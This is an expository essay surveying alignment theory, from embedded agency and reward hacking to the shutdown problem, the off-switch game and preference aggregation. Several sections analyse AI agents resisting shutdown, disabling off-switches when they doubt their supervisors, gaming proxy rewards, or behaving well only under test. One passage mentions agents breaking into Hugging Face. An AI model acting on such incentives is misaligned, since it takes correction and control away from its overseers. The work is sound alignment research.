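Finding those prices takes far too long for practical use, because the algorithm searches for them by brute force. With a hundred sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰⁰ possible price lists, or about 10²⁰⁰. The guarantees also don't cover any particular day. If someone replaces the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market still meets the criterion. Logical induction does badly on the test of whether a conclusion survives approximation, since a fast approximation need not inherit any of the guarantees. So far it is useful as a definition, which shows that good reasoning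 about unproved mathematics can have a precise meaning and that something computable can achieve it.

### Agents that are part of the world

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The agent receives observations, sends back actions, and can think for as long as it needs to. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant asked what changes when the agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. It can alter itself or build successors, and its own parts may work against it. It has to choose between actions even though its choice is already determined by its source code, which it can read.

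The last of these can go wrong in a simple case. An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The argument for DIMCID also applies here. If the statement had a proof, the agent would take the $5, so the first half would be true, and the second half would be true because its premise, that the agent takes the $10, would be false. By Löb's theorem a proof exists, so an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

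Everything the agent proved is true, but it mistakenly treated a true implication as an answer to the question "what would happen if I took the $10?" People who study embedded agency want a definition of such counterfactuals that rules out this mistake, but they have not agreed on one. So far the field has contributed more problems than theorems, and one of those problems is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction.

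### The record

The most thorough outside assessment of this work dates from 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned external reviews of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work it might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction.

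Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, explained his doubts about this work in 2017. He thought advanced AI might look much like existing machine learning, in which case theories of ideal reasoning might not apply to it. He also noted that the work had convinced few AI researchers. Dewey was right about the kind of AI people would build, since the strongest systems in 2026 are trained neural networks that nobody derived from a theory of rational agents.

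In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned the premise of the research by asking whether intelligence is more like momentum, which has a simple and exact theory, or like an organism's fitness, which depends on countless details. One reader responded with an imagined dispute about how planets move. People who insisted on circles would be wrong, but their successors would find the right law, while those who expected no simple rule would find nothing. Ngo replied that planetary motion happens to be easy to formalise, and that people who want to know what makes a start-up succeed make more progress by trying things.

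Commenters on Alex Altair's 2025 essay *Agent foundations* debated whether his work needed experiments. Altair had written that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to it, and that he couldn't experiment on powerful agents because they didn't exist. A critic answered that he could test his theories on people and existing AI models, and that without tests he would never find out if a theory was the wrong one. Another commenter, aysja, defended the approach by listing concepts that came from thought or mathematics first, including Turing machines and Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, and added that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that the successful physical theories survived because scientists then tested them.

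I think aysja is right about where concepts can come from, and the critic is right about what should happen next. Altair's reason for not experimenting has also weakened. Duclaux and colleagues could point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of those agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, and a theory of cooperation between programs ought to explain such behaviour.

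In January 2024, MIRI began putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and its agent foundations team left later that year. This judgement was about time, so it doesn't show that the theorems were useless. AI systems have since made proofs much faster to produce. Duclaux and colleagues finished their Lean formalisation in about two months, but they designed the definitions and statements themselves, and the field still lacks an accepted definition of a counterfactual.

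Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a good reply to the claim that agent foundations is inherently impractical. Kosoy also studies idealised agents, but she treats them as learning algorithms and tries to bound their regret, the amount by which they fall short of a stated benchmark. She drops the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is an exact model of the world. A hypothesis may describe only part of the world, and the agent judges each action by the worst case consistent with the hypothesis.

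Suppose an adversary controls two slot machines and can make the first pay anything from 40 to 60 cents each round, and the second anything from 10 to 90 cents. A player who knew these ranges could guarantee 40 cents a round by always playing the first machine. A player who doesn't know them has to learn which machine to play, and its regret after T rounds is 40 cents times T, minus what it has earned. Kosoy proved a bound on regret for a large class of such problems in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). If the regret is at most C√T, for example, then after a million rounds the player's average earnings are at most C/1000 below 40 cents a round.

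Such a bound applies after any finite number of rounds, unlike the guarantees of logical induction, so an engineer could check it against a running program. But it covers only agents far simpler than a language model, and to apply it to a trained network, someone would have to show that the network satisfies the bound's assumptions.

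## Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from what it does

Kosoy's bounds apply to agents whose goals and hypotheses a designer has written down. Nobody writes these down for a trained network, so people have to infer them, mostly from what the network does. Mistakes about either can be dangerous. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose goal is harmless but whose map wrongly marks a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic.

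### Utility functions and coherence

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences acts as if it were maximising a number. Take a finite set of outcomes, and call a probability distribution over them a lottery. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
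- Continuity: small changes in probability never abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

There is then a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary. Suppose getting gold is the best outcome, with utility 1, and getting nothing is the worst, with utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between silver for certain and a 70% chance of gold with a 30% chance of nothing, then silver has utility 0.7.

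The theorem doesn't imply that any trained system meets its conditions. Even if a system does meet them, the theorem doesn't limit its behaviour unless we restrict what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, we can give utility 1 to every history in which a program does what it would do anyway, and 0 to the rest, so even a program that prints the letter A for ever maximises expected utility.

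Rohin Shah used this point to argue that coherent preferences need not make an AI system goal-directed in any worrying sense. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still creates a pressure towards having goals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each improvement. After three trades, it has what it started with and is three cents poorer. Levine suggests that competition may weed out such agents over time.

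People in AI safety have often made the stronger claim that "coherence theorems" prove an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative, unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorem exists. The problem is that an agent's preferences may be incomplete. For example, an agent might prefer a new bicycle to a scratched one but have no preference between either bicycle and a piano. No utility function fits these preferences, because the piano would need the same utility as both bicycles. The agent might swap the new bicycle for the piano and then the piano for the scratched bicycle, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

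Defenders have pointed to other theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, but that one also assumes complete preferences. Others have asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete ones. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument from avoiding exploitation separately and also finds that it fails. I think Thornley is right about the logic. Grace's weaker claim survives, but it is a prediction about what training and competition produce, and a theorem about preferences can't settle it. (Reinforcement learning doesn't settle it either, since a system trained on a reward may pursue something else, as the coin agent did.)

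### Reading beliefs from a change of treatment

We can learn much more if we already know the agent's goal. Suppose an infection may be drug-resistant, and nobody can tell before treating it. Treatment A cures 90% of resistant infections and 20% of ordinary ones, while treatment B cures 30% of resistant infections and 70% of ordinary ones. If p is the probability of resistance, A cures the patient with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) and B with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p). These are equal when 1.1p = 0.5, so the better choice changes from B to A as p rises past 5/11.

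Now suppose an AI system chooses the treatment in a simulation. We know that it only wants to cure the patient, but not what it believes about the drugs. We make the infection resistant with probability α, tell the system so, and raise α from 0 to 1. If it switches from B to A at 5/11, its beliefs satisfy

(5/11)(a₁ − b₁) = (6/11)(b₀ − a₀),

where a₁ and b₁ are the cure rates it expects for resistant infections, and a₀ and b₀ those for ordinary ones. The true rates fit, since 0.6 is 6/5 of 0.5. But so does the belief that A cures 80% of resistant infections and 30% of ordinary ones, and B 20% and 80%. One switch gives one equation, and there are four unknowns.

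Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed how to get enough equations to recover a whole causal model. Their method assumes that we know the utility of each choice in each situation, which here means the cure rates. Suppose we want to know whether the system thinks that taking antibiotics causes resistance. Let p be the probability of resistance it expects if we give the patient a course of antibiotics beforehand. A's advantage over B is then 1.1p − 0.5. We can't observe p, so we mix this intervention with one whose effect we know. With probability q we give the antibiotics, and otherwise we make the infection ordinary, which puts A at a disadvantage of 0.5. On average, A's advantage is

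q(1.1p − 0.5) − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.1pq − 0.5,

which is zero at q = 5/(11p). If the system switches at q = 0.57, then p is about 0.8. A similar experiment in which we withhold antibiotics might give 0.3. The two answers differ, so the system behaves as though antibiotics affect resistance and don't merely go along with it.

The theorem repeats this for every probability in the model. Suppose the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ under every "local" intervention, which changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, and under every random mixture of these. The agent's choices then determine the probabilities in the true causal model, with an error proportional to δ when δ is small. If δ is zero, they also determine exactly which variables cause which, among those that affect utility. If δ is positive, some weak causal links may be undetectable.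 There are also rare exceptions at δ = 0, for example if a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but not their average.

These hypotheses are demanding. The agent has to know which intervention is in force and do well under all of them, including those that hide some of its inputs. Its decision also must not change the variables on which its utility depends, which excludes most tasks where an agent acts on its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this last condition. Their proof also uses exact knowledge of the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Levine lists the open problem of how many experiments are needed when each one shows only a single action drawn at random from the policy, and proposes starting with two binary variables. This problem would suit a mathematician new to the field because its definitions are settled.

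### Agents that can follow long lists of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion theorem for agents whose actions do change the world. The world has finitely many states, its rules stay fixed, the agent sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of up to n sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists. Suppose that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

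√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. We ask the agent to press it 100 times, and to commit beforehand either to at most k openings or to more than k. A good agent commits to whichever is more likely, so its choice changes as k passes roughly 100P.

The bound can be small even when the agent often fails. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. But an agent's behavior reveals nothing about the probabilities if it cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

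They suggest using the theorem for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions, and one could be recovered from a capable agent's behaviour. This is less useful for rare events, which are often the ones a safety specification is about. If an event's probability P is one in a thousand, the estimate recovered from even a perfect agent at 101 steps can be wrong by up to 0.0045, more than four times P, so the agent's behaviour could be consistent with the event never happening.

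Both theorems recover facts about the real environment, because they assume the agent does well in it. Richens and colleagues note that we could instead assume the agent does well according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong. The recovered model is closer to what people mean by an agent's beliefs, but this approach assumes that the agent has such a model and is trying to achieve the goal we gave it.

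### Three explanations of one policy

If we don't know the system's goal, we can't infer its beliefs from the switch at 5/11. The system might wrongly think that A cures only 80% of resistant infections, but value curing a resistant patient 20% more than curing an ordinary one. A's advantage with resistant patients is then 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, as before, so the system still switches at 5/11.

The ambiguity gets much worse if the agent may also be bad at pursuing its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to find the right pair (p, R) among all those with p(R) = π.

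Consider a doctor who can test for resistance, and who gives A for resistant infections and B for ordinary ones. The natural explanation is that the doctor wants to cure patients and knows how. Three others fit equally well:

- The doctor wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner produces this policy whatever R is.
- The doctor values the prescriptions themselves. R is 1 for each prescription the doctor in fact gives and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
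- The doctor hates these prescriptions. R is −1 for each prescription the doctor in fact gives and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

We could also reverse the natural explanation and say that the doctor wants patients to stay ill but is consistently very bad at achieving this. In fact, every reward function fits the doctor's behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward.

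Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying p to R gives the policy, so describing the policy takes at most slightly more code than describing any pair that yields it. Each of the three odd explanations needs only a few more lines once we have the policy, so none is much longer than the simplest pair. The natural explanation of a real person is probably much longer, because it has to record the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and what counts as "slightly more" depends on the programming language. The reversed explanation is about as simple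 as the natural one.

Stronger assumptions make the goal recoverable. If the agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough environments determines its reward function, except for its zero point and scale. A weaker assumption is that it chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If it then chooses A 73% of the time and B 27%, A's value is about one unit higher than B's, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. However, people make systematic mistakes, and under this assumption someone who misses the same deadline every month appears to want to miss it. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sightedness. Another approach is to learn how the agent turns goals into actions from tasks where the goal is known, then use that to infer its goals elsewhere.

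Behaviour alone can't confirm these assumptions, because the rival explanations all fit the same behaviour. A developer could partly check the last approach by giving a language model known goals in a simulation, fitting a planner, and testing its predictions on new tasks. But a model that pursued the assigned goals only during the test would also pass. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't cover evidence from inside a network, which developers can examine. A fixed rule might look quite different there from a comparison of outcomes, even if both produce the same actions.

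### Whether two minds must share concepts

Looking inside is useful only if the network's concepts can be translated into ours. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to prove when this must be possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is "natural" if it satisfies two conditions:

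- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that one reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly natural because it can be measured from any sizeable region, and once it is known, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one.

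Suppose both agents' latents satisfy mediation. The theorem states that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. For the "if" part, redundancy means that her latent equals both f(X₁) and g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant given Bob's latent, which therefore determines Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so each must determine Alice's on its own.

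The theorem also holds when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and Alice records which side came up more often in 1,000 flips. A second batch of 1,000 flips nearly always has the same majority, and knowing that batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about what Alice recorded. By the theorem, if the two batches are independent given some latent, such as the coin's bias, then that latent determines what Alice recorded to within about 0.12 bits.

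This doesn't prove that two minds must share concepts, because a natural latent may not exist. Suppose two sensors each show 0 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. Every combination of readings sometimes occurs, so the only quantity you can compute from either sensor alone, always with the same result, is a constant. A constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't make the translation easy to find or compute. To apply the theorem to a network, someone would also have to identify internal variables that satisfy mediation.

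Wentworth and Lorell cite three kinds of evidence that concepts converge in practice: studies that found interpretable features in language models, the success of merging separate networks into one, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which suggests that different networks develop similar internal representations. This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't test either condition. Networks that learn from the same human writing might share concepts for that reason alone.

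### Tests on trained systems

I don't know of a test of any of these theorems on a language model in 2025 or 2026. Richens and Everitt tested theirs on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables. Richens and colleagues used a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

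The closest evidence from language models predates both theorems. In an experiment that Richens and Everitt discuss, researchers trained a GPT-type model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the board position from its internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is a different kind of world model from the one in the theorems, because it represents the current position, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities of what happens next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the concept of a world model remains loosely defined.

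Language models also choose their words partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, and the 2025 theorem covers neither case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents. This makes it more reasonable to try an experiment on a language model, at least in a world small enough to list its states. Someone could write a text game with 20 states, give a model either-or goals, and compare the probabilities recovered from its actions with the game's real ones. They could also ask the model for its own estimates. If these differed from the ones recovered from its actions, developers would have a reason not to rely on what the model reports about its beliefs.

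## Stating objectives and getting a system to accept correction

Developers can try to give a system the right goal from the start instead of inferring its goal from its behaviour. They can't list everything people care about, so they need to know how much harm an incomplete objective does and whether they can correct the system later. There are good theorems on both questions, but each depends on a definition that somebody had to choose.

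### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by a list of numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increasing. The person gives a robot an objective that increases with some attributes and omits the rest, and the robot maximizes it.

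One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16, and the recommender maximises only revenue plus quality. If it shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and quality, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and during this stage the objective would look like a good one. Utility then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

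The loss is modest here because I assumed that no attribute can go below zero. The theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that for every number u, the possible states with utility at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, the robot eventually pushes utility below u if its objective omits an attribute that can fall far enough.

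The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the robot's objective among those with utility at least u, which exists by compactness. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to increase one that the objective includes. The new state is possible and scores higher, so its utility must be below u. Every other state that scores higher than the starting state also has utility below u, and the robot ends up among these states.

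Compactness is also necessary, because some incomplete objectives would do no harm if people were willing to trade well-being for revenue at a fixed rate forever. Under some further technical conditions, it is enough that each attribute matters less the more of it people have, which is true of most things.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, it can improve the others without harm. Or people can keep revising the objective to name whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires. Utility then rises at each stage, if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. This second method works only if the robot lets people revise its objective.

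### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the person prefers the reverse, so the two reward functions are hackable.

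If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the person's ranking of two fixed plans, but it can reverse the ranking of plans in which the robot acts at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the person. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9 to the person.

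This happens in general because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two nonzero linear functions are not positive multiples of each other, there is a direction in which one increases and the other decreases. If the available policies fill even a small region, the robot can move in that direction. Two reward functions are therefore unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because those also fill a region. For a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, there are always unhackable pairs outside these two cases.

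I think this theorem mostly shows that the definition is too strict. As shown earlier, if a proxy is within ε of the true value for every policy, optimising it loses at most 2ε of true value, yet such a proxy is almost always hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by comparing only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. That is closer to what a developer wants to know, although it leaves out the intermediate policies that training passes through.

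*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, to be safe, the objective a designer specifies must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true objective. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability q, where v is the lowest performance that counts as safe and q is roughly the performance that results from maximising an arbitrary objective.

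If v = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than the text a language model learns from. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other or, in a second version, about the values of outcomes outside its group. The bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real system.

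Their more encouraging theorem is that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a little information about the true objective can be better than no agent if its designer limits how hard it optimises. Developers already do something like this when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point during reinforcement learning.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted it to meet five requirements:

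1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach, rewarding the agent for its task while it is running and for shutting down after someone presses the button, gives it an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed unless the two rewards are equal. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 from the task. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains 0.06 for each percentage point by which it lowers the chance of a press. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains 0.05 for each point by which it raises that chance. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but it has to be reset whenever the reward the agent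 expects from the task changes.

Utility indifference makes an agent expect the same utility whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. If someone presses it, the method adds to the agent's utility what the agent would have expected from its task without a press, minus what it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when told to and, until then, acts exactly as if it believed nobody would press the button.

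Acting on that belief causes two failures. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It will not give up even a little performance on its task to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because it plans as though the command will never come. This violates the fourth requirement.

The other failure violates the third requirement. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent then gets 10 from the task if the button isn't pressed, and the correction term gives it 10 if the button is pressed, so it prefers to build the device. Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix this, but people who study embedded agency still haven't agreed on one.

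They found the problem with successors harder, because the fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth. An agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button has no reason to spend effort on other machines' off switches, but one told to protect those switches above all else might spend all its resources checking them. They also weren't sure what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

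Thornley showed that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. The first of his three theorems, as set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), concerns an agent that can press the shutdown button, leave it alone or make a press less likely. Under six assumptions, including that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, it will reliably prevent a press if it prefers some prospect it expects without a press to some prospect it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button.

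*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that in these theorems the same patience and ability to discriminate among options that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day for as long as it runs. If each day counts half as much as the one before, its future is worth only 2 units, so it would never give up more than that to stay on, while a patient agent might give up hundreds.

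Thornley proposes removing the preference that the theorem depends on. The agent would prefer better work to worse when the shutdown time is the same, but would have no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Its preferences would be incomplete, like those of someone who can't rank a bicycle against a piano. The dispute over coherence matters here because the solution may not last if training or competition pushes agents towards complete preferences.

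Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose dropping the third requirement and making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that escaped human control would switch itself off, which would also warn its developers about what it could do. Soares and colleagues objected that such an agent might deliberately do harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious.

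### Deferring to people who make mistakes

An agent might also accept correction because it thinks the person correcting it knows something it doesn't. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

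Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the plan being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is worth 9, because the person allows the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad.

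Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e,

which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the robot expects more mistakes than that, it does better by its own lights to disable the switch.

The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about people, which becomes more demanding as the robot grows more confident. If the robot thinks the plan is good with probability 0.99, it defers only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. The kind of mistake also matters. A supervisor who approves everything gives the robot an expected payoff of 7, the same as acting alone. One who blocks every bad plan but also a quarter of the good ones lowers the payoff to 6.75, so the robot acts without asking.

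Sometimes a robot shouldn't let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how reliable people are, and if that estimate is too low, it will bypass even reliable supervisors. Designers could make the robot less sure of its plans, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, however, that when people aren't fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The original game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. If there were others, the robot might disable the switch, learn more from them, and then decide for itself.

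### Making deference come first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes the assumption about people by rewarding deference directly. The agent gets five separate scores, in decreasing order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises a single weighted sum of these scores, but the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure of safety.

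In the off-switch example, weights of 84, 43, 42, 41 and 1 can satisfy the conditions of Nayebi's theorem for a single decision. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, so acting alone earns the agent 168 points less than waiting, and the task can never make a difference of more than 40. The agent therefore waits at any value of e, even for the toddler.

But deferring to a person with poor judgment can make the outcome worse. If the person errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 5.7 instead of 7, and if the person errs more than 9/11 of the time, it does harm on average. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. To get both, the theorem assumes "vigilance", meaning that the person always switches the agent off when that is the better choice given what they know. The assumption about people is now needed for a good outcome instead of for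 obedience. I think that is an improvement, because people can work on their own mistakes as long as the switch still works.

The theorem is less convincing when its hypotheses hold only approximately. Nayebi's abstract describes the learned scores as accurate on average (in mean-squared error), but the theorems bound the error in *every* possible history. The earlier example of a million plans shows why the difference matters.

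Another problem with the extension to many steps is that it applies only to agents that heavily discount future rewards. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. One of these margins is no larger than the fourth weight, and S is more than four times that weight, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9. An agent this short-sighted could hardly plan at all. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound on the chance of failure includes a factor that exceeds a billion after ten steps.

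Soares and colleagues also raised an older objection to this kind of design. They argued that penalising deception only encourages an agent to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Nayebi's truthfulness score, for example, penalises false statements but not true statements chosen to mislead.

### Combining many people's judgements

The discussion so far has assumed one person with one set of wishes, but developers train language models on the judgements of many people who disagree. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Different majorities of two then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each answer a number, and no three numbers can reproduce that cycle.

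Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Take any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking. The rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual's preferences always decide the group's.

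A standard reward model avoids this result by violating the second condition. It assumes that a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability exp(rᵢ)/(exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)), and training finds the scores r that best fit the comparisons. If each pair appears equally often and every answer has its own score, the fitted scores rank the answers by total wins. Suppose three raters rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, and each rater compares every pair. A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A would score higher than B because three of the five raters prefer it. Including C in the comparisons therefore changes the answer the system learns to give from A to B, even though the system never learns to give C.

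Another escape is to restrict how people can disagree. If raters differ only about the ideal length of an answer, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their own ideal, majority voting produces no cycles. With three raters who want 100, 200 and 500 words, 200 beats every other length. A third option is to measure how strongly people feel and add up the results, but this requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

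Real reward models can do worse than Arrow's theorem requires. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a reward model linear in an answer's features and trained on pairwise comparisons can prefer an answer that is worse in every respect. The paper also cites an Arrow-style theorem by Qiu for developers who have only a finite sample of preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy's result is more useful to a developer, who could test for that failure and change the model.

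### Choosing the requirements

Arrow's theorem shows which conditions conflict, but not which one to give up. In the example with five raters, someone might object that C is irrelevant to the choice between A and B. Someone else might reply that C reveals how much the minority dislikes A, since they rank A last, while the majority ranks B second. More mathematics wouldn't resolve this dispute, or the one over whether an agent may seek its own shutdown.

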